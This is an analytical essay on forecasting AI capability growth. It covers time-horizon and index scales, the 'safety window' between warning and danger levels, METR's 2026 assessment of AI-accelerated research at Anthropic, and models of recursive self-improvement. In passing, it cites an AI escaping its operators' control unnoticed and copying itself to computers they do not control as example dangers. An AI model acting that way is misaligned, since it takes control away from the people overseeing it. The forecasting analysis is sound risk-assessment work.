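If the warning level and the danger level are particular abilities, the choice of scale doesn't affect when AI reaches them. Let x be capability on one scale and y = f(x) be capability on another, where f is any function for which a higher x always gives a higher y. If the warning level is W on the first scale, it is f(W) on the second. Capability x reaches W exactly when y reaches f(W), so AI reaches the warning level on the same date on both scales. The same is true of the danger level, so the safety window is also the same.

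In the invented example, suppose that a problem becomes visible in systems with an 8-hour horizon and could cause a catastrophe in systems with a 160-hour horizon, about a working month. That is a 20-fold increase, or 4.3 doublings, which takes 17 months. On the index, the same increase is from 115 to about 136.6, which also takes 17 months at 15 points a year. The exponential formula for hours and the linear formula for index points therefore give the same window.

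### What the scale does change

People often forecast by extending a straight line, but a line that is straight in index points is curved in hours. Two forecasters might both see a one-hour horizon today and expect two hours in four months. The one who extends a straight line in index points predicts that the horizon will double every four months, while the one who extends a straight line in hours predicts that it will grow by an hour every four months.

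| Months from now | Straight line in index points | Straight line in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 7 hours |
| 29 | about 160 hours | about 8 hours |

The first forecaster expects a 160-hour horizon in about 29 months. The second expects it in 53 years, after 159 more four-month steps. The first expects 17 months between the warning at 8 hours and the danger at 160 hours, while the second expects nearly 51 years.

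After eight months the two projections differ by only one hour, so a single new measurement would not soon settle which is right. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake of seeing exponential growth on a scale that is already logarithmic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that if the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, the horizon in hours grows double-exponentially. If the yearly index gain in the example doubled from 15 points to 30, the horizon would be 512 hours after two years instead of 64.

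The choice of scale affects the fitted curve even when the data are the same. A fit in hours treats a one-hour error as equally serious for a system with a two-minute horizon and one with a ten-hour horizon, so the newest systems largely determine the result. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve this way and found that growth had already passed its steepest point in June 2025. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, where an error of a factor of two counts the same at every horizon, and finds steady doubling. Ge and colleagues presented their curve as a rival hypothesis, not as a rigorous forecast.

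### Which scale tracks harm?

A scale is useful for estimating a safety window if its growth is predictable and people can tell where on it the danger lies. Growth in index points is reasonably predictable, but it is hard to tell which score marks the danger level because an index averages over many skills. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized system may score low despite being very capable in its field. A system that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at everything else could become dangerous with an unremarkable score.

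Task length is easier to connect with harm, because many harmful projects would take experts a long time. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as a milestone partly because they could not rule out that such a system could cause catastrophic harm. But their tasks are mostly tidy software problems, and METR expects horizons in different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

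This mismatch changes the length of the window only if the two horizons double at different rates. If the horizon for some dangerous skill is always a tenth of the software horizon, and both double every four months, the skill reaches each level 13 months after software does. The window still lasts 17 months, because its start and end are delayed equally. If the skill's horizon instead doubles every eight months, the window lasts 35 months.

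That is mildly reassuring, because doubling times seem to be more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertain human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while plausible errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Still, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, so the 160-hour danger level in the example is far outside the range anyone can check.

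The required success rate also matters. Someone who can easily retry a cyberattack may need an AI that succeeds only occasionally, so even the 50% horizon could be too strict. An AI trying to escape its operators' control unnoticed might get only one attempt, so a 50% horizon would overstate how close it was to succeeding.

Research speed, meaning how much faster people develop AI with AI's help, is especially suited to tracking the danger that AI will accelerate its own development and shorten every later window for noticing and fixing safety problems. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer a version of this measure to the time horizon for forecasting an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. They doubt that any finite time horizon clearly marks that ability.

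Even here, the forecast depends on whether growth is measured from a speed-up of zero or one. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, and that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. The speed-up would then rise from 2 to 3 in five months and reach 20, the level he associates with an Automated Coder, in 21 months. If the whole speed-up instead grew by half every five months, it would also rise from 2 to 3 in the first five months but would take 28 months to reach 20. Lifland and colleagues also made forecasts from time horizons and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. They found this somewhat encouraging but remained very uncertain.

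Kokotajlo argued that economic output can lag well behind dangerous capabilities. If it does, someone estimating the window for noticing and fixing safety problems from output might conclude that it opens at a date when it has already closed.

People care about how much damage an AI could do, but nobody can measure that directly without risking the damage. It also depends on the defences in place. Researchers have to infer it from tests of narrower abilities, and it may not rise smoothly with any of them.

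### If risk rises in steps

Some dangers may appear only when AI gains a particular ability, such as copying itself to computers its operators do not control. Gradual progress can also make a danger appear almost suddenly. Suppose a harmful plan has ten stages that succeed or fail independently, and all of them must succeed. An AI that completes each stage 80% of the time carries out the whole plan 11% of the time. At 90% per stage, it carries out the plan 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time.

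If risk rises in steps, a smooth curve of average capability represents risk poorly, whichever scale it uses. The safety window still makes sense, because the danger level is already a threshold. But stepped risk is a good reason to define that level as a testable ability rather than a score. Kwa and colleagues note that many AI developers have committed to basing their safeguards on measures of specific capabilities.

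A sudden jump in capability leaves a shorter window for noticing and fixing problems if nothing milder comes before it. The warning level and the danger level are then the same, so the window is zero at any rate of growth. Whether that happens depends partly on what people test. If an AI completes each stage of the ten-stage plan four times out of five, the whole plan still fails about eight times out of nine. Anyone who waited for the whole plan to succeed would get little warning, but testers who tried the stages separately would see the AI complete most of them.

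## Which growth curve fits measured AI progress

Measured AI progress has been roughly exponential in hours of time horizon and roughly linear in index points, as expected from how the two scales are related. Progress has sped up on both scales since about 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether the pace increased once or is still increasing, and the two possibilities leave very different amounts of time to notice and fix safety problems.

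### The time horizon since 2019

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in a 2025 paper and found that the horizon of the best AI systems had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. They also tried a straight line in hours and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. According to METR, the exponential fitted much better than either.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In the new estimates, the doubling time depended heavily on the trend's start date. The last column below applies each rate to the earlier invented example, in which a problem becomes visible at an 8-hour horizon and could cause a catastrophe at 160 hours.

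| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Window at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 28 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 19 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 13 months |

Doubling times are shorter for later starting years, which suggests that growth in hours has been faster than exponential. Steady exponential growth would give about the same doubling time for any starting year.

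However, part of the change comes from the new task set. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the trend even though the models were the same. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. METR also had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust to uncertainty in the human times, but it could not test for another possible bias. The doubling time could change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts.

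Some of the extra speed may also come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. On METR's new tasks, the GPT-4 of March 2023 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025. The trends that start in 2023 and 2024 therefore both include the flat stretch. It can't explain all of the extra speed, because growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling every 3.7 months.

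Horizons kept rising with later models. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, but cautions that the figure is noisy. It also notes that the trend is exponential at an 80% success rate too. In May 2026, METR added both its warning about measurements above 16 hours and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

METR published new measurements that November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these measurements as getting harder to make. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the earlier chart showed a doubling every four months and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But the models did worse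 at work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

### Eight curves and four metrics

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared growth curves more systematically. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves are listed here from slowest to fastest growth, where y is the measure, t is time, and the other letters are constants estimated in the fit.

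| Curve | Formula | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and others | constant within each group |
| Broken line | a line with at most one bend | constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
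| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | rises at a speed that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | rises ever faster |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | rises without limit as t nears t₀ |

A curve with more parameters can nearly always fit its data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured how far off the curve's predictions were over the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. This method is called expanding-window cross-validation.

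On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, first appeared in late 2024. Scores jumped once when they arrived, and reasoning models then improved two to three times as fast as other models. At that pace, a safety window measured as the time between two scores on an index shrinks to between a half and a third of its length.

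The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. Its tests allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't aimed at such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This suits them to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scored attempts. Dangerous skills that are harder to score may not have sped up as much.

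Epoch AI could not identify a single growth rate. On each of the three measures, several other accelerating curves predicted about as well as the reasoning split. To test the rankings, the researchers removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in the daily series. They counted a curve among the best if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. A ranking that depends on one or two models can't show whether the yearly gain has stopped rising. The six-month forecasts make this even harder to determine, because a line and a gentle curve differ little over six months.

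The reasoning split doesn't identify a cause either, because around the time developers introduced reasoning models, they also used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power to answer each question.

### Did growth pass its steepest point in June 2025?

Progress can also follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025:

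time horizon = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The fitted curve is steepest at its inflection point, on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. With horizons measured in minutes, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes, respectively.

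Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because they fitted only their own curve to minimize this error. They also scored both curves on the data used to fit them, and had too few models to hold any back for a test. They consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

Newer models showed within months that this S-curve was wrong. Such a curve reaches exactly half its ceiling at its inflection, here around June 2025. The leading models released around then had horizons of 86 to 109 minutes on METR's old tasks, so the ceiling should be roughly three to three and a half hours. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, although the wide interval around that estimate included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling.

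Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model that is harder to reject. It treats the horizon as the product of base ability and reasoning ability, each following its own S-curve. Base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability was due to pass its own in June 2026. The model's predictions for dates before July 2026 are almost the same as those of METR's exponential, so measurements from that period can't distinguish the two. The continued exponential growth that METR reported in November 2026 counts against an early plateau, but it covers only a few months of the period in which the predictions differ.

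The reasoning behind this model is useful even if its dates are wrong. Suppose the effects of three techniques multiply, and each follows an S-curve. While all three are growing, their product grows like e^(3x). After the first levels off it grows like e^(2x), after the second like e^x, and after the third it stops. Growth from a fixed set of techniques therefore slows in steps. Growth in the time horizon has instead sped up. If the model's reasoning is right, developers must have kept finding new techniques, and the time horizon would plateau if they stopped.

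S-curves are hard to detect early because they fall behind an exponential gradually. If the two start out together, the S-curve's percentage shortfall equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. It is 10% below the exponential at a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% below at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the new tasks runs from about half the estimate to more than twice it, so one such measurement could easily miss a 10% shortfall. METR also notes that when an S-curve is fitted to data from its early part, small changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously.

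If progress levels off, the effect on the safety window depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling is below the danger level, the window lasts indefinitely unless someone finds a new technique. Leveling off makes almost no difference if the ceiling is well above the danger level, because capability is still growing nearly exponentially when it reaches that level.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public models are only part of what AI companies have built. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.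 Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

Anthropic could refuse METR's requests, and METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and described the important redactions in general terms. However, outsiders can't check the reasoning behind several of the conclusions.

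The main public estimate of the speed-up uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Because the result depends on the choice of analysis, it is more uncertain than the 95% interval suggests, especially at the low end.

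These figures can be converted into the time available to notice and fix safety problems. The recent AECI trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. If the time horizon doubles every five points, as it roughly did on the ECI, going from an 8-hour horizon to a 160-hour one takes 21.6 points.

| Speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Window |
|---|---|---|
| none | the pace before October 2025 | 17 months |
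| 1.1 | METR's lowest alternative | 16 months |
| 1.4 | other developers' models included | 12 months |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 9 months |
| 2.9 | METR's highest alternative | 6 months |

A safety window closes when any developer's system reaches the danger level, so the figure that includes other developers may be the best guide to how the window has changed for the world as a whole. If a company speeds up while catching up with its rivals, the window shortens by less than the company's own scores suggest. The 1.9 figure matters more once that company is in the lead.

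METR also made a broader judgment that drew on the redacted evidence. It thought that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used the company's private figures. One of these figures implied a speed-up of 1.97, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

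The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. METR had no decisive evidence for this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some of them put the speed-up from AI as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these answers little weight because the staff had not thought about them for long. METR also noted that AI had not yet carried out any major, high-impact model-training task on its own.

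Two things could have made the 1.9 too high. Anthropic may have tuned its models to the benchmarks in the index, so that scores rose faster than ability. Its progress before October 2025 was also comparatively slow, which makes the later pace look more impressive. The estimate also may not apply to less clearly defined work, because the AECI covers tasks with checkable answers.

### A steady index at Google DeepMind

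By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

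At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, and links it to a faster release schedule that includes four Gemini 4 models.

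Both statements can be true. AI might have begun to matter more after the October report, or it might have kept progress steady as improvements became harder to find. But frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can divide the same yearly gain among more models. Epoch AI guarded against this by also testing its curves on data that filled in the days between releases. Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't include a new measurement of the index, so the October report remains the better evidence about Google DeepMind's pace. At that pace, the time to notice and fix safety problems would be the same as before.

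Data on everyday work inside companies also suggest slower growth than METR's chart. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that benchmarks overestimated the length of tasks that models completed 80% of the time at work, by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google. At OpenAI, this length also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would imply.

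The slower growth matters more than the shorter horizons for a safety window, because the window's length changes only if the doubling time does. But four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a slower trend, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which some critics think is far ahead. Everyday work also includes messy tasks that may have little to do with a given danger.

### One change of pace or continuing acceleration

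The speed-ups at different companies may be a single event that reached them at different times. The commentator nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, that the best ECI scores started to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Each company's progress was roughly linear before and after its speed-up. The pace of the best scores didn't double a second time, as it would have if Anthropic's speed-up had added to OpenAI's.

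On this reading, Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI and got the same benefit. This fits Epoch AI's finding that separate lines for reasoning models and other models predict well, and the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers. METR's judgment that AI assistance now causes most of the acceleration is evidence against this reading, but METR's reasons are redacted.

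A jump in one generation of models could also look like faster growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models' scores alone could be explained this way, with a sudden rise at Anthropic's Mythos models and the same pace before and after. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that explanation, because they kept scoring above the old trend line, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a compromise, with a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, matched the data quite well.

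A jump between the warning level and the danger level shortens that safety window by months but leaves later windows the same length. A lasting increase in pace shortens all current and future windows, and if the pace keeps rising, each window is shorter than the one before.

Several steady trends added together can look like continuing acceleration. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of AI company revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic's share increased. Suppose one company earns 10 units and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 unit and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company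 has sped up. The combined growth rate can never exceed tenfold, so this kind of acceleration must eventually fade. Feedback in which better AI speeds up AI research has no such fixed limit.

AI's contribution to research could also be growing while measured progress follows a steeper but still straight line. Cotra argues this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), which discusses METR's findings. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI must contribute more and more to hold the new pace. If she is right, a steady index shows only that any feedback has not yet outrun the growing difficulty of the research.

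### How long it takes to tell the curves apart

A single change of pace differs little at first from continuing acceleration. An index rising by 29 points a year, as the AECI recently was, could keep that pace. In a second, hypothetical scenario, the pace doubles every year. The next table shows the window for the same 21.6-point climb in both scenarios.

| When the warning comes | Steady pace | Pace doubles every year |
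|---|---|---|
| now | 9 months | 7 months |
| in one year | 9 months | 4 months |
| in two years | 9 months | 2 months |

A repair that takes six months from the first visible sign would arrive in time for a warning today in both futures. For a warning a year from now, it would arrive in time only if the pace were steady. To plan for later problems, people would need to know which future they were in, and the index would tell them slowly:

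| Months from now | Points gained, steady pace | Points gained, pace doubles every year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 14.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 12.8 |

Two of the unreleased Anthropic models on METR's chart share dates with public models and differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. Compared with those gaps, the 0.7-point difference after three months would be too small to distinguish from noise. After six months the difference is larger, but one unusually strong or weak release could still create or hide it. The difference would be clear after a full year, but by then, if the pace had been doubling, any window that opened today would have closed about five months earlier.

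## When AI speeds up its own development

AI companies use AI to build better AI. Better systems do more of the research, which produces better systems sooner, so progress could keep accelerating rather than speeding up only once. This is called recursive self-improvement, and a runaway version that leads to far superhuman AI is called an intelligence explosion. Two forces work against this loop. Ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easy improvements first. New ideas also need testing, and experiments require computing power ("compute"), which better thinking alone can't supply.

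### What makes the loop strong or weak

Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI provides more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. The loop accelerates only if the three links together are strong enough.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of AI capability quadruples the research labor available. Compute for experiments stays fixed, so the pace of research rises only with the square root of labor, and quadrupling the labor doubles the pace. But each doubling of capability also makes the next improvement harder to find, which cuts the pace by 29%. The pace therefore rises by a net 41% with each doubling of capability.

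More generally, let labor grow in proportion to C^p, where C is capability. Let the pace grow in proportion to labor^q, and let rising difficulty divide it by C^d. The percentage growth rate of capability is then proportional to C^b, with

b = pq − d

In the example, p is 2, q is 0.5 and d is 0.5, so b is 0.5. If a shortage of compute lowered q to 0.25, b would be zero and growth would be exponential. If q fell to 0.1, b would be −0.3, and percentage growth would slow even though AI did more research every year.

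*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper published by Forethought, argues that the loop is probably strong enough to make progress accelerate. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. Software has probably improved faster. If that continued once AI did the research, progress would accelerate, and much more advanced systems could follow within months without extra compute. The paper names fixed compute as one of two major obstacles. This weakens the comparison, because companies' compute was growing during the same years and may have caused some of the improvement in software.

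### The window when growth speeds itself up

A single equation describes growth with feedback:

dC/dt = a · C^(1+b)

The left side is the rate at which capability rises, and a is a constant. Dividing both sides by C gives the percentage growth rate, a · C^b. If b is positive, this rate rises with capability, so growth is faster than exponential. If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is −1, capability rises by a fixed amount each year.

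To find the safety window, collect the capability terms on one side and add up the time from the warning level W to the danger level D:

**window = (W^(−b) − D^(−b)) / (ab)**

The formula approaches the exponential one as b shrinks toward zero, although setting b to exactly zero would mean dividing zero by zero. When b is small, W^(−b) is close to 1 − b · ln W, and D^(−b) is close to 1 − b · ln D, so their difference is close to b · ln(D/W). Dividing by ab leaves ln(D/W)/a, which is the exponential window with a as its growth rate.

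In the earlier example, capability starts at 10, a problem becomes visible at 50, and it could cause a catastrophe at 100. Let every curve start with the exponential case's growth rate of 50% a year:

| b | Reaches 50 after | Reaches 100 after | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.1 years | 10.7 years | 4.6 years |
| 0 (exponential) | 4.0 years | 5.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.25 | 3.3 years | 4.3 years | 1.05 years |
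| 0.5 | 2.7 years | 3.4 years | 0.65 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.2 years | 0.25 years |

With b at 0.5, the danger arrives about 2.3 years earlier than under exponential growth, and the window shrinks from 20 months to less than eight. People who relied on recent experience would also overestimate the time they had left. At the warning level, capability would have risen from 24 to 50 over the past year. If they expected the same percentage growth to continue, they would predict 11 months until it reached 100.

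A slow response also becomes a much bigger problem. If people need two years to get from the first sign of a problem to a working fix, the sign must appear below a capability of 44 under exponential growth, and below 19 with b at 0.5. Stronger defences also add less time. Raising the danger level from 100 to 200 lengthens the window by 1.7 years under exponential growth, but by only five and a half months with b at 0.5. In that case the window can't exceed 2.2 years however high the danger level is, because capability in the equation reaches infinity 4.9 years from the start.

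Real capability can't become infinite, so the equation must fail at some point. This leaves more time to notice and fix safety problems only if growth slows before capability reaches the danger level. The value of b also depends on the scale used to measure capability. For example, squaring every capability score would halve b, but rescaling doesn't change any of the predicted dates.

### Cotra's estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers

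METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which may seem modest next to these curves. In her November 2026 essay, Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Cotra treats overall capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so the growth rates of the two add. If each originally contributed one unit of growth, the total was two. To double that to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms originally supplied two-thirds of the growth, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

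Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √labor × √experiment compute

If compute doesn't change, doubling the pace takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times, so she estimates that the labor speed-up is four to nine times.

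That would have been enough to double the pace at first. But AI must contribute more and more to keep up that pace as easy improvements run out, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up is now about tenfold. She compares it to a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days for each day outside. This is much more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because a larger team spends more effort on coordination and some steps have to wait for others.

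The tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption that the pace of progress rises with the square root of labor. If the pace rose with labor to the power 0.7, the range of four to nine would become 2.7 to 4.8, and with a power of 0.3 it would become 10 to 39. The figure is also sensitive to the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If overall progress had become only 1.3 times as fast, and algorithms used to supply half of it, the same steps would give a labor speed-up of about 2.6. Cotra finds her estimate surprisingly close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, but those informal answers add little support.

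According to the essay's subtitle, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds. Researchers who already do a year's work in about a month would soon need less and less time. Nobody has measured whether the acceleration compounds. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026), the blogger Linch writes that superhuman AI could come as early as 2028 or 2029 if the doubled pace was a one-time jump, and that 2027 becomes increasingly plausible if the pace keeps doubling.

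### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, revised its forecasts within days of METR's report. It forecasts two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is roughly an AI that a company would choose to have without any human researchers over having the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

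Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | What it extends | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | AI's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential | The labor speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Automation trend | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
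| Rising effect of each index point | The extra research speed that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Feedback | The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The linear method gives an earlier date than the exponential one because the two methods extrapolate different quantities. Linear growth in research taste can correspond to a steep curve in research speed, just as linear growth in index points corresponds to exponential growth in hours. Lifland and colleagues suspect that extrapolating the labor speed-up exponentially is too conservative, but also that staff may be overestimating the speed-up.

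Only the full model lets automation speed up later progress. It simulates many possible futures under different assumptions. The group kept the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, based on its interpretation of METR's report. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

With feedback, the SAR arrives only five to seven months earlier than on the straight line. Feedback matters more afterwards, when AI does all the research. The group's median date for TED-AI is July 2027, according to the post by ronbodkin discussed below. If the SAR marked the warning level for some problem and TED-AI the danger level, there would be about five months between them. That estimate is rough, since the gap between two median dates need not equal the median gap. The forecasters' overall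 judgment is also more cautious than the July date, as they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They all think the SAR will likely come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

These dates deserve less confidence than their agreement suggests. Nearly all the methods rely on evidence from one company, so an error in that evidence would affect most of them. The group's previous forecasts, less than three months old, had also failed badly. Even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times by November. Lifland and colleagues considered whether the model's settings or its structure were wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Keeping only the matching runs doesn't solve this problem, because those runs were unlikely under the old model, and if its structure is wrong, they are wrong too.

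Others were also surprised, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

### What the speed-up reveals about the loop

AI could soon automate all AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Davidson therefore separates two conclusions that people have drawn from METR's report. The report made him much more confident that full automation is coming soon, but only moderately more confident that progress will accelerate once it arrives.

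His view changed most on how capability translates into research labor. A moderate rise in the capabilities index brought a large increase in useful research labor, so p in the formula above may be higher than he thought. In a revised version of the post, he adds that the cause could be better coding help than expected, better research ability, or something else.

The link from labor to total effort, q, is harder to judge. Some economists had argued that a shortage of compute would stop extra labor from helping much. Davidson thinks the roughly doubled pace rules out the strongest versions of that argument. It doesn't rule out a shortage that becomes serious later, which he always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers couldn't discover them without those runs, however much labor they had. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic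 redacted the analysis behind that finding.

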